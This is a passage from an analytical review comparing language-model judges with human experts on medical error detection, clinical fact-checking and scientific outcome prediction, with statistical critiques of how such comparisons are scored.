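Experts have an advantage when the answer key is their own panel's majority vote. Each expert matches the majority of three unless both colleagues disagree, so experts who are 75% accurate match it on 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 81% of items. A model that is 80% accurate but has no vote matches it on only 0.80 × 0.844 + 0.20 × 0.156 = 71%. The experts therefore appear ten points better than the model, although they are five points less accurate. The physicians in *JHealthBench-L* probably had this advantage.

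A leave-one-out reference compares each expert only with the verdicts of other experts, so no expert gains from agreeing with their own verdict. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared each of three physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician settled the items on which those two disagreed. If all four were right 75% of the time, each physician would score 67% by this method, correctly below the model's 71%.

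Zhao and colleagues' own items were 1,296 decisions about whether a model's answers met particular medical criteria:

| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge against the majority of three physicians | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Average physician against the other two and the adjudicator | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.810 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with other physicians. The model judge scores slightly higher, but the two rows use different references. An unusually strict fourth physician would have lowered the physicians' scores without affecting the model's. The judged answers also all came from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On whether an answer applied medical evidence correctly, the model judge's macro-F1 was 0.848 and the physicians' average was 0.801, but the physicians often disagreed with each other. Zhao and colleagues attribute the model's higher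 score there to ambiguous cases and do not claim that it was better. A fairer comparison would score the model against the same references used for each physician.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For a choice between fixed verdicts, it works as follows:

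1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same verdict as the model, and how many gave the same verdict as the annotator left out. The higher count wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items won by the model and the share won by the annotator.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε.
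5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it meets the condition for at least half of them.

The margin reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the test is more lenient when the annotators are experts, whose labels cost more. With enough items, a model could win ten percentage points less often than every expert and still pass. A pass shows only that the model is an acceptable substitute at its price, not that it is as good as an expert.

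They also prove that a judge gets the best possible score by always giving the annotators' majority verdict. This judge ties with the left-out annotator when that annotator voted with the majority, and otherwise wins, because more of the remaining annotators support the majority verdict than the dissenter's. A model that correctly departs from a mistaken majority therefore scores lower than one that repeats the mistake. Keys written by experts have the same problem.

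With a small change, the test can measure accuracy when an answer key exists. The tester compares the model and each person with the key instead of with the other annotators, and sets the margin to zero. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 in an examination while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. This version helps test whether a model outperforms experts, while the original helps decide whether to replace them.

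In the original experiments, with models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed. No model passed on the tenth, which contained expert comparisons of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended the method to datasets in which different people label different items. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when each used its best prompt.

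One of these datasets, a collection of labelled photographs called CIFAR-10H, had a separate answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were also accurate. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate judges when people are nearly always right. It is weaker evidence for hard medical or mathematical questions, where the annotators make more mistakes and the model may share them.

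Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when chance-corrected agreement among the annotators is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that guessed at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The experts who compared research reports agreed 58% of the time, which is about 0.16 after correcting for chance if they chose each side about equally often. By this standard, they showed too little agreement to establish a shared verdict that a model could be tested against.

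### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose that one judge is right 80% of the time and another 85%, and that both review the same items. The number of items needed depends on how often exactly one of them is right, since items that both get right or both get wrong do not help to separate them. If this share is D and the gap in accuracy is g, the number needed is approximately

n = 7.84 × (D − g²) / g²

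This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of five points, g is 0.05.

| Share of items on which exactly one judge is right | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 306 |
| 15% | 463 |
| 29% (independent errors) | 902 |

Shared errors make agreement between two judges harder to interpret, but they make a difference in accuracy easier to detect. The 350 pairs in JudgeBench would be enough to reliably detect a five-point gap only if exactly one of the two judges was right on no more than about 11% of pairs. Its 42 coding pairs would be too few. For a single judge with 80% accuracy, the margin of error on 42 pairs is about 12 points in either direction.

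The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a 20-point gap requires roughly a sixteenth as many items as a five-point gap. This is why the alternative annotator test can work with 50 to 100 items when its margin is 0.2. A tester needs several hundred items to show that a model is within five points of an expert.

Several verdicts on the same response are not independent, since a confusing response may cause several mistakes at once. Zhao and colleagues had 1,296 decisions from only 159 clinical cases, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole cases.

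The number of experts also limits the comparison. If experts' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of eight points, the average of three randomly chosen experts has a standard error of 8 / √3 = 4.6 points, however many items they judge. A model's five-point lead over these three could easily come from which experts took part. With 20 experts, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

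## Results in medicine

### Inserted errors in clinical notes

In MEDEC, Ben Abacha and colleagues report that two doctors were right 79.6% and 71.6% of the time when judging whether a clinical text contained an inserted error. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 70.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that models did well but doctors still outperformed them.

The models judged all 925 texts in the test set, but the doctors annotated only 569, according to Ben Abacha and colleagues. The published scores confirm that the sets differed. A model's score of 70.16% corresponds to 649 texts out of 925, but no whole number of texts out of 925 gives either doctor's score. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) compare newer models with the same two doctors in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* and add that the doctors had only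 242 texts in common. A score of about 75% on a few hundred texts has a margin of error of three to five points. The first doctor's nine-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore probably real, but the second doctor's 1.5-point lead could be due to which texts that doctor happened to read.

The doctors gave the same answer on 69.0% of the 242 shared texts. They would have agreed on about 63% if their errors had been independent and their accuracy on these texts had matched their overall accuracy, so they probably shared some errors. Testing only the first doctor would have shown a clear win for doctors, while testing only the second would have shown a draw.

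The result also differs between the two parts of MEDEC, the rewritten examination questions and the real hospital notes.

| Judge | Texts from examination questions | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Second doctor | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| o1-preview | 72.9% | 57.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within about two points of both doctors on the hospital notes, which have the more independent answer key. o1-preview beat the second doctor on the examination texts, but its score was 15 points lower on the hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues point out that the examination questions were public, while the notes were private. Training on the questions may therefore have helped o1-preview, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the notes than on the examination texts.

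### Newer models on the same test

Ahmed and colleagues tested nine models on MEDEC, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from 2025. Their most successful method searched the training set for the ten solved cases most similar to the text under review and added them to the prompt. With this method, GPT-5 reached 74.1% and GPT-4.1 reached 72.9%, both between the two doctors' scores.

Both models beat both doctors on a stricter measure, which gives credit for a text with an error only if the judge names the right sentence. GPT-4.1 scored 70.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.8%, while the doctors scored 65.9% and 66.8%. On the hospital notes, the first doctor's accuracy fell from 76.0% for judging whether there was an error to 41.8% when the doctor also had to name the right sentence.

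The solved cases account for most of this lead. Without them, GPT-4.1 scored 65.7% on the stricter measure, about the same as the doctors, and 68.1% on whether there was an error at all. Ben Abacha and colleagues do not mention giving the doctors similar cases to study. A doctor who had just read ten solved examples might also have improved, if only by learning what kinds of error the annotators tended to insert.

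The judges also made their mistakes in very different ways, which accuracy does not show. Both studies report the share of each type of error that each judge found. Combining these shares with the overall accuracy gives each judge's sensitivity and specificity. For the doctors, this calculation assumes that the texts they read had the same mix of errors as the whole test set.

| Judge | Errors found | Correct texts passed | Accuracy |
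|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | about 81% | about 78% | 79.6% |
| Second doctor | about 71% | about 72% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 78% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 38% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with ten similar cases | 67% | 79% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 with ten similar cases | 95% | 52% | 74.1% |

GPT-5 missed one error in twenty, far fewer than either doctor, but it reported errors in almost half of the correct texts. Ahmed and colleagues consider it particularly valuable where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. It would suit a first screening, with a doctor then reading the flagged notes, much better than automatic grading, where it would mark many correct answers as wrong.

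The judges' corrections are harder to compare. Ben Abacha and colleagues scored them by how similar they were to the reference correction in words and meaning. The second doctor scored 0.71, o1-preview 0.70 and the first doctor only 0.45, even though the first doctor was the best at detecting errors. This doctor tended to write longer corrections, and a correct diagnosis scores lower on similarity if its wording differs from the reference.

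### Errors in radiology reports

In a 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors in 200 radiology reports, about as many as human readers did (summarised in Yi, Chen and colleagues, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 2026).

A newer OpenAI model did worse in a 2026 study. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, took 256 real reports and made four versions of each, every version with a different type of error. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. Combining their results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports gives the following rates:

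| Type of error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion in the right frontal lobe becomes one in the left | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | Calcifications in the brain become "metal calcifications" | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A stable cancer becomes a progressive one | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | A normal chest report calls for an urgent CT scan | 78% | 66% |

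The models did best on the last two types, in which one part of the report conflicts with another. A careful reader with little medical training might notice that a report with no acute findings should not call for an urgent scan. An impossible finding may not conflict with anything else in the report, so the judge has to know that it cannot occur. According to Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, GPT-4 in the earlier study did particularly well on surface errors, such as misspellings and omissions, and worse on complex ones. The two studies' results are therefore more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Prompts may also explain some of the difference, since Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues deliberately used a plain prompt without examples or tuning.

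Their study is weaker evidence that radiologists would have done better. They say a trainee would immediately recognise the impossible findings, but they tested no human readers. They also call the findings obvious, which is debatable for some. Calcium is a metal, so a reader could take "metal calcifications" for clumsy wording. A wrong side is also hard to detect from the text alone unless the report mentions the side elsewhere. Because every report in the test contained an error, a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

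Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues take their only human benchmark, 82.7%, from a study by Gertz and colleagues. But they attribute this figure to GPT-4 in one passage and to human radiologists in another. They use it as the human figure when they say that GPT-4.1 came close to radiologists on recommendations in X-ray reports.

### Radiologists and models on real errors

Two hospital studies in China tested radiologists and models on the same reports, using errors that radiologists had made in their ordinary work. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, started from reports that hospital staff had later modified. Eight people and two models reviewed 100 reports containing 120 errors in total and 100 reports without errors.

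| Reader | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Junior radiologists (average of two) | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists (average of two) | 78% | 0% |
| Physicians from other specialties (average of two) | 66% | 13% |
| People who were not physicians (average of two) | 38% | 17% |

None of the differences between DeepSeek-R1 and the radiologists is statistically significant. With only 120 errors, the study could not reliably have detected a gap of five points, so it shows only that they performed similarly, within a fairly wide margin. The models clearly outperformed the physicians from other specialties, who found fewer errors and raised more false alarms. Physicians who are not radiologists are therefore poor substitutes for radiologists on this task, and a study that recruited general physicians instead would have found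 the models well ahead.

The total also combines types of error on which the model and the radiologists had different strengths. DeepSeek-R1 found 93% of the errors of wording and meaning, compared with 74% for the senior radiologists. The junior radiologists found 84% of the errors involving superfluous material, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-R1, but there were only 19 such errors.

The way the researchers made the answer key may have helped DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked the errors, then language models including DeepSeek-R1 searched for any that were missing, and a senior radiologist accepted or rejected each suggestion. The senior radiologist could keep false suggestions out of the key, but errors that DeepSeek-R1 could recognise were still more likely to be included. Zhou and colleagues also excluded controversial reports and those that required another look at the scan. This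 made the key more reliable but removed cases in which a radiologist's training might have mattered most.

Their results also suggest that real errors are harder to find than inserted ones. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of 148 errors inserted into English-language reports, but 83% of the 120 real ones. The two sets of reports were also in different languages, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 found 65% of the real errors in the researchers' larger test set, well below the 82.7% it found in the study by Gertz and colleagues.

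The other hospital study found the largest lead for a model over human experts in any of these comparisons. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two senior radiologists label 95,582 reports without seeing any model's output, then drew 300 of the reports with errors for a test. Three radiologists with 10, 6 and 3 years' experience correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the 335 errors in those reports. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, correctly classified 96%. The radiologists spent about a minute on each report and the model about six seconds.

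These percentages count an error as detected only if the reader also assigned it to the correct one of five categories, such as omission, inconsistency or confusion of left and right. The radiologists had training in the categories and five practice reports, but this scoring favors a model that follows written definitions closely. The scoring may also be why radiologists who did similar work scored so much lower here than in Zhou and colleagues' study. Every report in the test contained an error, so the test could not compare false alarms.

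Results from the full collection favor the model more strongly. Qwen3 found 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained errors, for an F1 score of 0.94 against the final key. The two senior radiologists who made the key had an F1 score of 0.79 against each other before they settled their disagreements. The published agreement figures imply that each would have scored about 0.89 against the final key, assuming that they flagged about equally many reports. Qwen3 thus matched the key more closely than the radiologists' first verdicts did. Neither the model nor the radiologists saw the scans, so the comparison covers only errors that are visible in the text.

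False alarms matter more in ordinary work than in these tests because few reports contain errors. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 4.6% did, so a judge with GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity on MEDEC would raise about ten false alarms for every error it found. Yi and colleagues list a system for checking radiology reports in which 6.3% of the alarms were right, rising to 15.9% with an added verification step. Qwen3's 90% is much higher, though differences in what each study counted as an error could explain part of the gap.

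### Facts checked against a patient's record

In the remaining studies, the key consists of physicians' own verdicts, so a high score shows agreement with physicians and not necessarily accuracy.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, studied summaries of hospital stays, some written by doctors and others by a language model. They split the summaries of 100 patients' stays into 13,290 statements, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock". For each statement, three clinicians decided whether the patient's record supported it, failed to support it or did not address it. The work took 25 clinicians a total of 1,618 hours. The researchers used the majority verdict as the answer key, and additional physicians settled the 478 statements without a majority.

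The automated system retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record and gives them to a model judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Chung and colleagues tested it on whole sentences and on single claims extracted from them. For summaries written by a language model, they report these figures:

| | Whole sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge against the clinicians' key | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Clinicians against one another | 84.7% | 88.5% |

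The researchers conclude that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. Their abstract compares the model's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second for claims. When both are measured on the same unit, the model still scores higher, clearly for sentences and barely for claims. But the researchers scored the model against the combined verdict of several clinicians, and each clinician against only one colleague at a time, whose own mistakes can lower the clinician's score.

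It is possible to estimate how the clinicians would have done against the same key. Suppose that two clinicians agree on a share A of the statements and that, whenever the three are not unanimous, exactly one dissents. Then the average clinician matches the majority on a share of

(1 + A) / 2

A single clinician's estimated agreement with the majority is about 92% for sentences and 94% for claims. By this measure, the model and the clinicians are level on sentences, and the clinicians lead by about five points on claims. The estimate overstates the clinicians' agreement because their own votes helped form the majority, so a leave-one-out comparison would probably give a result between the two comparisons. The evidence better supports the model being roughly equal to a single clinician than being superior to one.

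The key is also weakest on unsupported claims, which are what a developer would use such a judge to find. The clinicians readily agreed that a statement was supported, but when at least one of them marked a statement as unsupported, any two of the three agreed only 34.0% of the time. That figure is low partly because selecting statements with at least one "unsupported" verdict brings in every split vote. Even so, all three clinicians must rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported, so the key often records only a narrow majority on these claims.

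Both the clinicians and the model judge had more difficulty with summaries written by doctors. The clinicians agreed with one another on 73.3% of the single claims and 66.6% of the sentences. The doctors who wrote the summaries knew things that were missing from the available notes, so a true statement could have no support in the record. Even when Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts, the model judge matched the key on only about 79% of these statements.

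### Grading answers to medical questions

HealthBench tests models on conversations about health, and physicians judged whether each response met particular criteria, such as advising emergency care when necessary. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 as a grader. Its agreement with physicians was between 55% and 75%, as was agreement among physicians.

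Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They passed 77% of the responses overall, so they would often have agreed by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.38. These figures also imply that one physician marked against another would have a macro-F1 of about 0.69, so GPT-4.1's 0.709 is about what one would expect from another physician.

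Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. They attribute the other 81.8% to the particular case. A developer would therefore probably reduce disagreement very little by adjusting for each physician's strictness or removing outliers. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

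The 81.8% includes real differences between responses, since some met the criterion and others did not, so it does not measure how much disagreement is unavoidable. The researchers' separate analysis of disagreement is more relevant. In that analysis, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation. The rest could come from ambiguous cases, different medical opinions or carelessness. Physicians did not grade the same response twice, so the data don't show whether a grade was a considered opinion or a slip.

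A separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked necessary context or were ambiguously worded. The odds of disagreement on these questions were more than twice as high as on questions without any uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A developer might therefore get more consistent verdicts by adding missing context than by recruiting more physicians, although missing context explained only about 3% of the total variation. The researchers also found no benefit from matching physicians to their own specialty, but this result is weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases assigned.

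Physicians disagree about real patients too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases. On HealthBench, physicians likewise agreed most about clearly good or bad responses and disagreed about those in between.

### German questions with ten physicians

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) introduced MedQADE in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. It contains 3,800 questions with answers from five language models. All ten physicians marked the answers to a core of 200 questions. For the other 3,600, two physicians marked each answer and a third settled their disagreements. Nine models then served as judges.

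The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694, just below the 0.709 that the physicians reached when each was compared with the others' combined verdict. But pairs of physicians compared directly with each other averaged only 0.612. If this lower figure had been the benchmark, the model would have appeared to outperform physicians on the same answers and verdicts.

Philipp and colleagues also found that four of the five models that had written answers rated their own more favourably than judges from other families did. Models usually favoured other models from the same company too. A developer who uses one model to compare products from several companies may therefore get a biased ranking, even if that model agrees well with physicians on average.

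The judges also rarely indicated uncertainty. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of the answers, and the two strongest judges never abstained. Physicians abstained more often as they found the questions harder. A developer can send the items one physician abstains on to a second physician, but these judges would flag almost no items for review. Physicians' abstentions are an imperfect signal too, because physicians agreed little on which questions were difficult (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was 0.208).

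### Judges that succeed on one clinical task and fail on another

A single agreement figure may also depend heavily on the task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physicians' scores from seven earlier studies of clinical reasoning. They gave models the original scoring rubrics and measured how often the models' scores agreed with the physicians'. These are the best results by any of three commercial models, used without further training:

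| Task | Best model judge | Model judge and physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer, a set of teaching cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Cases from a Boston emergency department | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
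| Grey Matters, questions about managing patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

The best model for each task exceeded the physicians' level on three of the five tasks, by one to five points. But the best model varied by task, and someone who has to choose a judge in advance cannot know which model that will be. On the Landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of responses, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Claude did well on emergency cases.

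The models were not consistently strict or lenient, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct their scores. Claude gave the published diagnostic cases an average of 71% of the available points, compared with 88% from physicians. On the emergency cases, it gave 82%, compared with the physicians' 78%. A published rubric evidently leaves much to the marker's judgment, and each model applies it differently. Buckley and colleagues could improve a smaller model by training it on physicians' scores.

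Unlike Philipp and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found that judge models did not systematically prefer their own answers on the four tasks where this could be checked. The detailed rubrics may have reduced favouritism, or the models may differ. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a judge is impartial just because another study found no bias.

### The comparisons side by side

The figures below can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies use different measures. The last column shows where the model and the experts were given different items or scored against different answer keys.

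| Study | Answer key | Experts | Model judge | Model's result | Experts' result | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, whether there is an error (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | Inserted errors | Two doctors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 79.6% and 71.6% | One doctor clearly; the other about level. Different sets of texts |
| MEDEC, which sentence is wrong (Ahmed and colleagues) | Inserted errors | The same two doctors | GPT-4.1 with ten similar cases | 70.4% | 65.9% and 66.8% | Model, with solved examples and on a different set of texts |
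| Gertz and colleagues, as summarised by Yi and colleagues | Known errors in 200 radiology reports | Radiology report readers | GPT-4 | 82.7% | Similar | Draw |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | Inserted errors | None | GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | Not measured | No comparison |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real errors, confirmed by a senior radiologist | Four radiologists | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 80% (junior) and 78% (senior) | Draw; the model helped to make the key |
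| Wang and colleagues | Real errors, agreed by two senior radiologists | Three radiologists | Qwen3 | 96% | 67%, 53% and 45% | Model, when the category of error must also be right |
| Chung and colleagues, single claims | Clinicians' majority verdict | 25 clinicians | Llama 3.1 70B with retrieval | 88.8% | 88.5% | Unclear, because the clinicians faced one another and not the key |
| HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Physicians' verdicts | 186 physicians | GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 of 0.709 | About 0.69, estimated from their disagreement | Draw |
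| MedQADE (Philipp and colleagues) | Physicians' verdicts | Ten physicians | Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa of 0.694 | Kappa of 0.709 | Physicians, by very little |
| Buckley and colleagues | Physicians' scores | 11 physicians | Best of three models for each task | 68% to 91% | 67% to 95% | Models on three tasks, physicians on two |

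## Results in science and mathematics

### Predicting neuroscience results

The inserted errors in MEDEC contradict either medical knowledge or the rest of the note. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) altered texts so that nothing in them looks wrong. They took abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers, from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. They left the background and methods alone and changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They also changed later references to the result, such as "this decrease", to match. The reader sees both versions and picks the original. Because both are coherent, the reader has to work out from the methods what the experiment probably found.

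The test, called BrainBench, has 200 altered abstracts written by neuroscientists and 100 written by GPT-4. Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists online and excluded 31 who had failed attention checks, ignored the rating scales or admitted cheating. The other 171 had an average of ten years' experience, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or university staff. Each chose one abstract from each of nine pairs, six altered by neuroscientists and three by GPT-4, and rated their own expertise on each pair. Luo and colleagues discarded choices made in under five seconds and choices about studies the participant recognised.

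The models did not answer a question at all. Luo and colleagues gave a model each version separately and calculated its perplexity, which is low when the model considers the text probable. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a typical probability of one in eight per token. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

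Fifteen open models from 2022 and 2023, including versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the neuroscientists. Every model beat the neuroscientists' average. The neuroscientists were right 66.2% of the time on the fifth of answers for which they claimed the most expertise. Results were similar for the abstracts that GPT-4 had altered.

The experts made about 1,000 choices on the abstracts that neuroscientists had altered, so the models' 18-point lead is far too large to be due to chance. If each expert is right 63.4% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five experts would be right about 74% of the time, which narrows the gap but is still below the models' average. The experts were also not allowed to look anything up, which favoured the models.

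### What could explain the models' lead

The models' training data might have included the original abstracts. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing each text's perplexity with how well a standard compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but to which the model assigns a high probability is likely to be memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But for models with known training data, the measure barely distinguished articles in the data from articles outside it. It can detect a famous speech that appears thousands of times in the training data, but probably not an abstract that appears once.

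As a better check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. The smallest version scored 63%, the same as the experts, and the largest scored 72%. Memorised abstracts can't explain all of the models' lead over the experts, though they could explain some of the nine-point gap between the largest version and the average of the fifteen models.

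The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered result, so they were using the background and methods, not just picking up on awkward wording.

How they used this information is less clear. Luo, Ramscar and Love (*Beyond Human-Like Processing*, 2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with the characters in reverse order, so that "neuron" became "noruen". On reversed BrainBench abstracts, the smallest model matched the experts and the largest beat them. The reversed models scored slightly higher than models trained on normal text, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that such models learn patterns of any kind, and that their success is not evidence that they process language as humans do.

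The models may still know some neuroscience, because reversing a text keeps all the information in it, and a model can learn from words spelled backwards that one brain region inhibits another. But a high score on BrainBench is poor evidence that a model follows the logic of an experiment as an expert would. In the original study, the difficulty of the abstracts was also strongly correlated between models (0.75 on average), but only weakly between models and experts (0.15). Noise partly explains the second figure, because only about five experts judged each abstract, too few to measure its difficulty well.

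The answer key records what a journal published, so it doesn't depend on the participants' opinions, but some published findings don't replicate. A model trained on the literature learns what neuroscientists tend to report, whether or not it is true. The participants knew they were looking for the published version, so doubtful findings probably explain little of the gap between experts and models. They still limit what can be concluded from the gap, because the models may be better at predicting what gets published than what is true.

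The result is also hard to apply to the model judges that developers use. Luo and colleagues needed access to each model's internals to calculate perplexity, and many commercial products don't allow that access. Models tuned for conversation also did worse than their untuned versions, and a model judge is normally a conversational model that states its verdict in words.

### Choosing the better research idea

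Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions of AI research outcomes. Each item describes a goal, the benchmarks that measure it and two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The task is to choose the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. The correct answers come from published experiments, and both results in a pair come from the same paper so that the conditions match. Sixteen students checked the items over four rounds, which left 1,585 pairs. In each pair, at least one idea appeared after the main model's training data ended.

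Wen and colleagues compared experts with a model on 45 pairs from five topics in language processing. They recruited five researchers for each topic, who spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The model was GPT-4.1, further trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with a program that found and summarised related papers.

| Who chose | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
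| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Specially trained GPT-4.1 with related papers | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues' system got seven more pairs right than the expert panel. They call this "a large margin", but if the system and the panel made independent errors, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The evidence that experts are bad at this task is stronger than the evidence that the system is better. Individual experts matched their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would each match their majority 69% of the time. Choosing the best expert after seeing the scores also inflates the experts' score. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five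 people guessing at random would score about 69%, more than the 60% the best experts scored.

On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77%, so it clearly can predict results. That score depended on the further training. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, as did other models of the time, such as o3. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but they used a two-order rule like JudgeBench's, so these models may have had some ability. Still, nothing suggests that an ordinary model judge would have done well. Small models with special training also matched or beat frontier models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which uses results from public leaderboards.

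A predictor could also do well by always choosing the newer idea, because researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it was not simply choosing the newer one. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have been trained on. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), too few to rule out guessing.

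### Why predicting a finding differs from judging a response

BrainBench and the study by Wen and colleagues test whether someone can predict a finding, which is a different skill from judging a response, as raters who supply preference labels usually do. A physicist can check a written solution for a wrong step, but when two abstracts report opposite results, more careful reading may not show which is right, because that depends on the outcome of an experiment. An expert could therefore score 63% on BrainBench and still be excellent at finding mistakes in an explanation of how neurons work.

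Knowing thousands of papers also helps with prediction, which gives a model an obvious advantage. Luo and colleagues suggest that their approach may work less well in mathematics, which relies more on deduction. Their results are direct evidence about only a few kinds of label, such as a researcher's choice between two proposed experiments. A developer who needs such labels should be wary of paying experts for their intuition, and should run some of the experiments if possible.

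The remaining studies in this section all concern judging: someone has written an answer, and the expert or model has to mark it.

### Physics questions, essays and plots

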